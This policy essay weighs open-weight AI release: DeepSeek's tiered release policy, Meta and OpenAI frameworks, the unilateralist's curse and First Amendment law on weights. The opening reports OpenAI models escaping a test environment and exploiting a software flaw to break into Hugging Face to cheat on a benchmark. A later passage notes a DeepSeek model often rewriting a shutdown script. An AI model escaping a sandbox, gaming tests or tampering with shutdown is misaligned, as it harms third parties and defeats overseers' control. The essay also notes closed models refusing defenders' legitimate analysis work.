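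The signers have a better case in cybersecurity, and an incident that same month gave them an example. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's systems in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. According to Axios, the company turned to open models that it could run itself. Defenders sometimes can't wait for a supplier's permission to use a model on malicious code.

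The incident is weaker evidence for publishing new frontier models. Hugging Face managed with models that were already public, and a company that hosts its model could approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models. But this would leave out many smaller organizations, and nobody knows beforehand who will be attacked.

Amodei presents the biological example as a worry and wants pre-release tests to settle such questions, but tests can only partly do so. A test can measure how much a model helps with one step of an attack, but not how quickly defenders would respond, because that depends on hospitals, software companies and governments that the test doesn't include. An assessor will have to judge the speed of the defenders' response separately for each danger.

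### Commercial interests on both sides

Critics suspect that companies selling hosted access stress the dangers of open weights because limits would remove their cheapest competitors. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three biggest names missing from the first version of the letter, would also gain most from a crackdown. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and accused it of opposing a ban while trying to prohibit whatever makes such models good. They disagree, for example, about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Anthropic wants a crackdown on companies that do this on an industrial scale, while Masnick regards it as ordinary learning from other people's results.

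Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese models, that it would protect American AI companies from competition, and that such protection has never been his goal. He asks instead for mandatory safety tests of both open and closed models. His denial deserves some weight, since a company that only wanted protection would have had good reason to support the ban or stay silent. But a rule that applies equally to all models can still favor hosted ones. Brooks argues that closed developers can comply more easily with licensing and liability rules because they control who uses their models, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalizing open weights would privilege closed systems. An unequal burden doesn't prove favoritism, however. If an open model is more dangerous because strangers can remove its safeguards, a fair test will be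 harder for it to pass.

The letter's supporters have interests too. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face, according to Gladstein. Replit builds its coding products on other companies' models and would benefit from cheaper ones. Its president told Forlini that he welcomed the price pressure from China. OpenAI may have wanted to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Masnick thinks OpenAI and Google signed because their absence was drawing attention. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model, so they gave up little by signing.

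All sides have a financial interest in this debate, so the most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. Amodei says that open weights strengthen competition, even though his company sells closed models. Nvidia profits from open models, but it signed a statement that their developers can't control them after release. An assessor can rely on both statements, but should look for independent evidence on whether a particular model is dangerous.

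### When it pays to wait

An owner that is unsure whether a model is safe can postpone the choice between publishing it and withholding it forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication yields 5 units of benefit per period for 10 periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it causes 600 units of harm. The owner can publish now, or spend one period finding out for certain whether the model is dangerous and then publish only if it is safe.

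| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 50 | 50 − 600 = −550 | −10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 45 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 45 | 45 − 600 = −555 | −15 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to learn whether the model is safe is by far the best choice here, even though it probably is. Waiting gives up 5 units of benefit in the first period and carries a 10% chance of giving up the remaining 45, for an expected loss of 9.5 units. In return, it avoids a 10% chance of the harm. The expected loss and the expected harm are equal when the harm is 95 units. If the possible harm is smaller than that, the owner should publish at once.

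If the owner learns nothing by waiting, the delay wastes 5 units. The owner should then publish immediately if the harm would be below 500, and never if it would be above 500. Most real tests are informative but imperfect. A test that misses one dangerous model in five but never flags a safe one would make waiting worth 29.4, still far better than publishing now.

The example assumes that the benefits are steady, that nobody can recall the weights or limit the harm, and that no other company publishes a comparable model in the meantime. If another company did, waiting would prevent less harm. The example also assumes that the public gets nothing from the model until publication, which is usually too pessimistic. If hosted access safely provided 3 of the 5 units per period, both during the wait and afterward if the model proved dangerous, waiting would be worth 46.2, and the harm at which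 waiting breaks even would fall from 95 to 38.

In the original example, each extra period reduces the value of waiting by another 4.5 units, so an owner should be able to say what it expects to learn and by when. Brooks opposes restrictions that rest on speculative risks, but he would accept, if necessary, a requirement that frontier developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testers and document their decision. This would be a short wait with a definite purpose. His objection is strongest against an owner that cites uncertainty year after year without running any test that could reduce it.

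## Release rules that owners set for themselves

Owners that publish weights mostly set their own release conditions, and few have written down what would stop a release. DeepSeek did so on December 3, 2026, in its 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The company releases most of its weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use them for almost any purpose, so a rule that could block a release is a real change for DeepSeek.

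By December 4 the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to Guancha 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which gave no reason. Reporters had already read it and users had saved copies, and their accounts agree on the main terms. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao 赵, 2026) describes it as the public summary of an internal framework, so DeepSeek may have more detailed rules that it has not published.

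### What DeepSeek's policy requires

DeepSeek says that it will keep publishing weights and that it does not regard openness as a risk in itself. The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, including help with designing, obtaining or spreading them
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large numbers of people or a few powerful decision-makers
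- loss of control

Hosted access and open weights need separate approvals. A model can therefore pass for use on DeepSeek's own servers and still fail for download.

Zhao reports that before either kind of release, DeepSeek must answer three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release make the risk acceptable. Liu 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question with deception, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. An assessor should treat that question as less important when the weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model can change its inclinations by fine-tuning. The question still matters for loss of control, because the people at risk include honest users who run the model unmodified.

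DeepSeek also tests models with its service-level safeguards switched off. *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (Liu and TechNode, 2026) says this applies to every model the company plans to publish. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng 程, 2026), the longest account of the document, lists the test only among the conditions for the middle of three tiers. The broader reading makes more sense, because a filtered model's score would be a poor basis for choosing a tier. The test is weaker than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss on either reading, because switching off outside filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and press accounts of the policy mention no retraining for harmful tasks.

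The tier depends on how the model compares with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. DeepSeek makes this comparison separately in each area and ignores the model's overall ranking.

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary assessment.
- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open model but falls short of the closed frontier. DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis", apply its safeguards strictly, with preference for those that still work after release, finish the tests without service-level safeguards, consider releasing in stages, and get the explicit approval of its ethics committee.
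- L3: The model matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company documents that margin internally.

A red line is a level of danger that a model must not reach. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha, there are five across the four areas, and each takes account of where the model will run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. It is harder for a developer to change red lines quietly when other organisations wrote them, though Concordia AI is also the consultancy that DeepSeek paid to assess V4 Pro.

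Along with the tier, DeepSeek records the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contributions of the release. Recording the cumulative contribution is a sensible response to the rising baseline, the problem that many small steps can add up to a large one. Cheng doesn't report how large the cumulative contribution must be to stop a release.

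DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can then pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to iFeng 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may invite outside experts but does not have to. ChinaTechNews reports that the company must keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases. This separation helps, but the committee that approves the release still consists of employees, some from teams whose job is to release products.

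Each published model must come with a model card that confirms the assessment, names the risks it covered, summarizes the results and gives the reasons for release. After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about the model and take feedback. Cheng also reports that the license and terms of use will cover the harms named in the policy. The MIT license seems unable to do this, because it doesn't restrict harmful uses.

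The policy also lists theft of the weights as a source of systemic risk and promises security against it. A company committed to open weights has thus accepted both parts of the hazardous-material view, at least for its strongest models. It will guard some weights and refuse to publish some in order to protect the public.

### Three invented models

Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100, and the strongest open model scores 60 in every area and the best closed model 80. DeepSeek uses expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, so the scores only make the cases easier to follow.

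| Invented model | Cyber | Chemical and biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Highest tier | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | L1 | DeepSeek may publish them after the ordinary assessment |
| B | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | L2, for cyber | DeepSeek may publish them if it meets the extra conditions and the committee agrees |
| C | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | L3, for biology | DeepSeek withholds them unless it documents a safety margin |

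Model A gets the easiest treatment, which is mostly reasonable for a model that adds little to what people can already download. But L1 doesn't require a red-line analysis. Suppose the red line for biology is 45 and another company has already published a model that scores 60. Model A would also be over the line, yet it would go through the ordinary procedure. DeepSeek might still stop it at that stage by finding the remaining risk unacceptable, but it's unclear from the published terms whether it would.

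Model A might also add risk that its scores don't capture, for instance by running on cheaper machines than the stronger open model. Bad results on tendencies are also awkward to classify. Concordia AI placed the August version of V4 Pro below the best open models in every area it tested, so that version would probably have been rated L1, even though it often rewrote a shutdown script.

The ratings also depend on how hard the testers try. If a model could score 70 but the testers get it to score only 55, they will put it in L1, and it will never reach the committee that might have noticed the mistake. A company in a hurry has no reason to look harder. Asking an outside team to check the L1 ratings as well as the higher ones would help.

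Model B goes to the committee because of its cyber score alone. Its other scores don't change this, because DeepSeek publishes one set of weights and can't withhold only the hacking ability without changing the model. The committee would want safeguards that still work after publication, and few good ones exist. DeepSeek could weaken the model's hacking ability and test it again. If the cyber score fell below 60, Model B would become an L1 model.

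Model B's owner could also wait. If another company published a model that scored 75 in cyber, Model B would drop to L1 without any change to its weights. This follows from judging models by their marginal risk, and it is defensible when the other model really is as dangerous. It also means that a careless company's release loosens the rule for everyone else who follows it.

The policy gives the committee much freedom over Model B. The committee has to consider a staged release but apparently doesn't have to choose one. The requirement for a documented margin applies to L3, so a model in L2 might be released even if it falls just short of a red line. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also takes into account the benefit to defenders, who can run open models on their own machines. This benefit could decide whether a cyber model is released, but the accounts give no method for comparing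 it with the harm.

DeepSeek would release Model C's weights only if the red-line analysis came out well. Otherwise the model would stay on the company's servers, if it was approved for hosted access at all. Accounts of the policy give no minimum margin, so it is unclear how good the results would have to be. ChinaTechNews reports no commitment to publish the full analysis. Two committees could read the same results and disagree, as the biosecurity board did over the bird flu papers.

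A model isn't too dangerous to publish just because it reaches the frontier. Model C could be well below the red line if the best closed models were still of little use to someone trying to make a weapon, but no honest analysis could clear it if those models had already crossed that line. A model's tier determines how closely DeepSeek must examine it, and at L3, publication depends on whether the model crosses the red line.

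The frontier's position is also somewhat uncertain. DeepSeek compares its models with closed models it can access through a controlled interface, but the most capable closed models may be available only to invited users or only within the companies that made them. Leaving those out makes the policy stricter, because a model reaches L3 sooner when it is compared with less capable models.

### How Meta and OpenAI decide

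Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, describes catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and the steps someone could take to cause each one. If a model would significantly help someone carry out such a plan, Meta rates the risk high and does not release the model, open or hosted, until it has reduced the risk. If the plan would be possible only with the model, and Meta can't prevent this, it stops development. Meta may release models that would give no significant help.

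Meta would therefore withhold Model C if it brought somebody significantly closer to a biological catastrophe, however it ranked against other models in biology. Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, the rule doesn't loosen automatically when a competitor publishes a stronger model. It can still loosen over time, because Meta measures a model's help against the tools people already have, and somebody has to decide whether those include the latest open models. The 2025 text also had no category for manipulation or loss of control, so a model that resisted being shut down would not have triggered the rule. Meta has shown that it will hold a model back, since it kept the weights of Muse Spark private after safety reviews.

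OpenAI asked both kinds of question about gpt-oss. It would have had a reason to withhold the weights if the model had rated High after hostile fine-tuning, or if it had been a big advance on existing open models in biology. But this was one release, and OpenAI publishes weights much less often than DeepSeek or Meta has.

Some developers prefer to weaken a model rather than withhold it. Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights, according to Guancha, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This keeps the model available for other uses, but it works only if fine-tuning can't restore the ability. An owner that relies on this approach should have someone try to do so before release.

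Meta starts from what a person could do with the model, which is the best of these approaches for deciding whether the model is dangerous. DeepSeek's comparison with other models is better for judging whether withholding the model would achieve much. A careful owner needs to do both, and also to retrain the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a good self-imposed rule leaves the release decision with the owner. This has advantages, since the owner knows the model better than anyone, has the staff and computing power to test it, and can change its methods in a week, while a legislature might need years. But when several owners have similar models, the public's safety depends on the least cautious owner.

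Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when each member of a group can act alone and the effects fall on everyone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think that publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

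Everyone in the example makes a careful, good-faith estimate of the value of publishing, but the estimates vary. If any member can publish alone, the group acts on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high. That estimate tends to be higher in larger groups.

Suppose that ten owners each have an equally dangerous model, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten avoid this mistake is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With two owners that chance is 19%, with five it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. To reduce the risk for the group of ten to 10%, each owner would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

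DeepSeek's tiers could make this worse. If one owner published by mistake, the best open model would be stronger, and the other nine could then put models slightly weaker than that one in L1, which would make them easier to publish.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should lean toward doing what the group would do. They can share their evidence, take a vote or defer to an institution. If none of this is possible, an owner can consider what the others' restraint implies. Suppose an owner initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and every owner's tests are right 90% of the time. Its own tests indicate that the model is safe, but two other owners run independent tests on equivalent models and both find danger. The odds are then 9 to 1 that the model is dangerous, and the first owner should hold back despite its own result.

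That reasoning works only if the owner knows why the others held back. A company that sells hosted access might withhold a harmless model's weights to protect its profits, so its decision not to publish wouldn't be evidence of danger. Owners would have to share test results as well as watch each other's release dates.

### Shared mistakes and a single regulator

The 65% figure assumes that the owners' mistakes are independent, but they are not, because owners use many of the same tests, hire from the same pool of experts and read the same research. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them published would be 10%, the same as for a single owner.

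The owners' errors are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw in the tests misleads every owner, and that otherwise they err independently, with each owner wrong 10% of the time overall. The chance that at least one publishes is then about 45%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse but don't remove it. They also mean that when all the owners are wrong together, there is no dissenting result to warn them.

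Another reply is that a regulator can err too. Suppose one regulator decides for all ten owners and misjudges 10% of models, whether dangerous or safe. It would let out 10% of dangerous models, compared with 65% when the owners decide separately, but it would also block 10% of safe ones. The owners would almost never block a safe model, because all ten would have to misjudge it, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

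Whether a regulator does better than the owners depends on the stakes. If one model in ten is dangerous, the regulator does better whenever publishing a dangerous model does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as withholding a safe one. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, the ratio has to exceed about 18. A model that could help start an epidemic would easily exceed both ratios. A model that writes more convincing phishing emails might not, and the case for letting owners decide is much stronger there. The stakes would have to be higher to justify a regulator that was less competent than the owners or that bent to political pressure.

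A middle course is for each owner to keep the decision but publish only if its own outside evaluator agrees. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger. The chance that a given owner publishes a dangerous model then falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does falls to just under 10%. This is about as safe as having the regulator decide, and if a model is safe, at least one owner would still almost always publish it.

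The benefit comes from the evaluator's independence, so an internal committee can't provide much of it. DeepSeek's ethics committee will presumably see the results from the company's own testers, so it will probably miss whatever they missed. An evaluator would provide more of the benefit if it ran its own tests and the owner could not drop it after an unwelcome result.

### An owner can change its own policy

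The rules so far rely on owners to follow them even when doing so is expensive. Liu doubts that companies will keep their own commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A developer whose rival has just published a popular model will feel that conflict most strongly, and that same developer interprets the rule.

Companies do sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI reported on November 18 that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to have more time for safeguards. Delaying training sets a company back by months, and it can resume whenever it chooses. These decisions are therefore decent evidence that safety staff have some influence, but weaker evidence that a company would decide never to publish a model.

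An owner can also rewrite its policy instead of breaking it. At DeepSeek, the ethics committee that approves releases also reviews major revisions to the policy, so the same employees could relax a condition and then apply the relaxed version. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The exception is understandable, because holding back achieves less once someone else has published. But if every owner has such an exception, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

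Owners need some freedom to revise their rules, because tests go out of date and a company that could never amend its policy would either write a vague one or be stuck with a bad one. An owner could keep that freedom and still be accountable if it announced changes in advance, explained them, left old versions online and never applied a looser rule to a model it had already tested. DeepSeek's document disappeared within a day, which falls short of that standard even if the reason was trivial, because outsiders can't tell whether the company withdrew the policy, corrected it or moved the file.

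Publishing a policy gives it some force. Once DeepSeek has said that it will withhold any frontier-level model that lacks a safety margin, journalists, customers and its own staff can object if it publishes one anyway. But they would first have to know that the model was L3 and lacked the margin. DeepSeek assigns the tier and can keep the margin analysis private, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether it had followed the rule or waived it.

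## Whether freedom of speech protects publishing weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts what the government may do, so a free speech question arises when the government forbids an owner to publish weights or makes it ask permission first. The owner could then claim that posting weights is a form of speech. A US court would have to decide whether it is and, if so, whether the government has a good enough reason for the limit. No such question arises when companies follow their own release policies, as DeepSeek and Meta do, and the amendment leaves them free to keep their weights secret.

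Since at least 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models, supporters of open release have argued that freedom of speech protects publishing weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication, and a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights could hinder scientific discussion. No US court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech, so lawyers argue from cases about encryption programs, DVD software, gun designs and the hydrogen bomb.

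### What the government would have to prove

The First Amendment hardly restricts the government if weights are not speech, and the owner has to look for other legal protection. If weights are speech, how far the Amendment protects publishing them depends largely on what kind of limit the government has chosen.

Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which stops speech before publication. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) notes that courts start from a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban, such as a court order blocking a newspaper article, from a licensing scheme, which courts accept more readily if it has enough safeguards. Most useful limits on weights would take one of these forms, because punishing an owner after publication doesn't remove the copies from circulation.

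Courts also ask whether a law restricts speech because of its content. If it does, they apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing terrorism, and that the law restricts no more speech than that interest requires. If the law is aimed at something other than content, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest then only has to be important, not compelling, and the law doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

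A ban on posters about cannabis restricts speech because of its content, while a ban on loudspeakers at night applies whatever the speaker is saying. Rules about weights are harder to classify. A rule against publishing the weights of models that can design a pathogen could be a rule about a dangerous tool, like a rule about explosives. But testers learn what a model can do mostly by reading the text it writes, so a court might decide that the rule is about content.

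### Encryption and DVD software

The best-known case on computer code is also the weakest precedent. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle when encryption software counted as a munition. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

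A district court ruled that Bernstein's paper and source code were speech, and that object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was too. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but only on the source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and it expressly left object code undecided. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the dispute ended before it ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, although other judges still use its reasoning.

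*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website and challenged the export rule that restricted it. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rule was lawful.

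*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful for judging a limit on weights. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and film studios obtained a court order against posting it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order, because the law was aimed at what the program did to DVDs and any effect on the exchange of ideas was incidental. The harm in that case, copied films, was minor compared with an epidemic, but no experiment was needed to show that the program worked, whereas the government would first have to prove that a model was dangerous.

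Later decisions mostly follow the same pattern. Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer charged with exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. He argued that code is speech, but the court let the charges stand. Mark and Scher conclude that the government tends to win these cases because judges accept its reasons for regulating what software does, whether or not they consider the software speech.

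### Files for printing guns

The most important recent decision concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. After the company settled a dispute with the federal government in 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The company sued, and on February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

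The court accepted that code can be speech but refused to assume that it always is. Someone who wants protection has to show that their particular use of the code communicates ideas, and "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose is not protected. The judges borrowed an example that the law professor Orin Kerr had used against the *Junger* decision, that robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, but this doesn't make the robbery speech.

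Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files expressed, so the ruling leaves room for a better complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' prospects because it confirmed that some code qualifies as protected speech. The decision binds courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, but a Supreme Court ruling would apply nationwide. In August 2026, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected automatically or only with further signs of expression, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

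An owner of weights would have trouble passing the Third Circuit's test. Nobody chooses the individual numbers in a language model or can read them by opening the file, whereas a designer chooses the shape of every part in a gun file and other designers can open it and see those choices. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights blog, suggests that publishers might qualify by adding expressive material to their files. This probably wouldn't help an owner of weights, because the owner could publish the added material by itself and the rule would affect only the rest of the file.

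### The hydrogen bomb article

Cases about journalism, not code, show how far the government can go in restricting material that is undoubtedly speech and also very dangerous. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to prove that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

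In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge in Wisconsin thought the government had met that standard. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was about to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The judge ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that a nuclear war would end everything, including free speech.

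The article was written in English for ordinary readers, so an owner that persuaded a court to treat weights as speech could still lose if the danger were grave enough. But the case is a weak precedent, because no higher court reviewed the order and the government dropped the case when another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.

The 1979 order could do some good only while the information was hard to get. A government that asked a judge to block the release of one model when people could already download a comparable one would be in a similar position to the government in 1979 after the letter appeared. The measured lag of a few months between closed and open models is therefore relevant in court as well as in a risk assessment.

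The judge in 1979 also knew that hydrogen bombs work. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks. The evidence has since improved for hacking, where researchers have watched a published model turn security fixes into working attacks. For biology, the government would still have to rely mostly on exams, written plans and simulated tasks.

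### Whether weights carry ideas between people

Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, thinks weights are clearly not speech, because people use them to make a machine act rather than to explain things to each other, as they do with source code. He prints a few lines of code for a toy model, which a beginner in programming could follow, next to a sample of its weights, from which even an expert would learn nothing.

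He considers the objection that scientific data, such as seismograph readings, are just as unreadable and may still deserve protection. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to study what the numbers describe. He allows an exception when someone posts weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

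Rozenshtein developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Lawfare, 2024). They add that no person writes the weights, because an automated process sets them. Trevino and Nikolich reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights* (2026) and classify sharing weights as conduct.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that language models are close to pure speech and that limits on publishing them should face strict scrutiny. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. In his view, a language model's weights represent an enormous collection of human speech, and people decided what to include and how much each part should count. The Supreme Court protects editors who make such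 choices, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it extended that reasoning to social media companies that select and rank other people's posts.

He doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, yet the music on it is protected. A model also has a point of view. One trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

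The two theories differ most clearly when applied to the same three items.

| | Rozenshtein | Paradis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a language model | Instructions to a machine, generally not speech | Close to pure speech, so strict scrutiny |
| Training code | Often speech, because programmers read it | Mostly instructions, so intermediate scrutiny |
| Paper describing the model | Speech | Speech |

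Paradis writes about algorithms in general rather than training code, and he doesn't discuss papers, but those answers follow from his reasoning. Under Rozenshtein's theory, the government has the most freedom to regulate the weights, which strangers would need to misuse the model, while under Paradis's it has the least freedom over the weights and more over the software. Paradis suggests that lawmakers could regulate the distribution of some algorithms instead, but this would do little about a dangerous model, because software for running models is widely available and the same program can run a harmless model or a dangerous one.

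Paradis is right that the weights being unreadable can't by itself settle whether freedom of speech protects publishing them. His comparison with a compact disc is less convincing. A disc plays back what the musicians recorded, while a model produces text that nobody wrote and that its owner may never have imagined. He admits that a model abstracts from its sources far more than a recording does, but sees no existing legal rule that makes this difference matter. A court could create one, and the Third Circuit's demand for proof of expression is a step in that direction.

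His argument also covers only language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data gets. His strongest point would therefore not apply to models trained on protein sequences, and some of those models could help design dangerous viruses.

Rozenshtein's theory is weakest when an owner has deliberately trained a model to hold certain values. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden 2026) applies a recent Supreme Court decision about wedding websites to Claude. The Court treated the websites as pure speech because they would use original words and pictures to celebrate a couple. Anthropic's employees similarly write a constitution of values for Claude, and the company uses it in training. A law that dictated Claude's values would raise a serious First Amendment problem. A limit on publishing models that are good at hacking would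 be different, because Anthropic could still publish its constitution and train other models on it. The weights are also an unreliable way to spread a message, since anyone who downloads them can remove the owner's values by fine-tuning.

The government's reason for acting may therefore matter more than the nature of the file. Courts might disagree about an order that blocked a model because tests showed it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. But an order that blocked the same model for criticizing the president should fail on either theory. Salib and colleagues say that courts would rightly strike down a law against AI systems criticizing the government.

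### The rights of people who use a model

An owner could also rely on its users' rights. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information no matter who or what produced it, including text written by a language model. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959 it had overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because booksellers who were liable for every book would stock fewer, and readers would lose books they had a right to buy. Barthold concludes that the government can't get around the reader's right by restricting the source.

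Rozenshtein's paper is about what models write and doesn't discuss licenses for publishing weights. Its argument applies only partly to weights. He accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code were not speech. But most people use models on the owner's servers and never need the weights.

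This reply works well for someone who wants a model's answers and has hosted access to it. It works less well for a dissident who can't safely send questions to a company, or for a researcher who needs to alter the model. It would fail if the government restricted hosted access too, because then nobody could read the model's answers. A government that wants its limit on weights to survive a legal challenge therefore has a reason not to restrict hosted access.

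Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech either. In a 2025 case about a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. She doubted that the chatbot's words reflected anyone's expressive choice. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

### What a license would need

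Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, which they compare to object code. The comparison gives them less support than they suggest, because the *Bernstein* panel left object code undecided instead of refusing to protect it. Their advice to lawmakers doesn't depend on it, though. They recommend assuming that models will get strong protection and writing the law accordingly. They expect a license for releasing models to survive even then, if it has four safeguards taken mainly from cases about film censors and city permits:

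- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

A court might not require all of these if it found the license unrelated to content. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the same project as a starting point. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and thinks the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulation.

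Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because the protections are useful even if a court later decides that the weights' owner had no right to them. If a law let an agency refuse permission whenever publication was "against the public interest", with no deadline and no appeal, officials could use it to punish a company they disliked. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally blacklisted Anthropic and violated its freedom of speech, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won*. That case did not concern publishing weights, but it shows why an owner might not trust an official with unlimited discretion.

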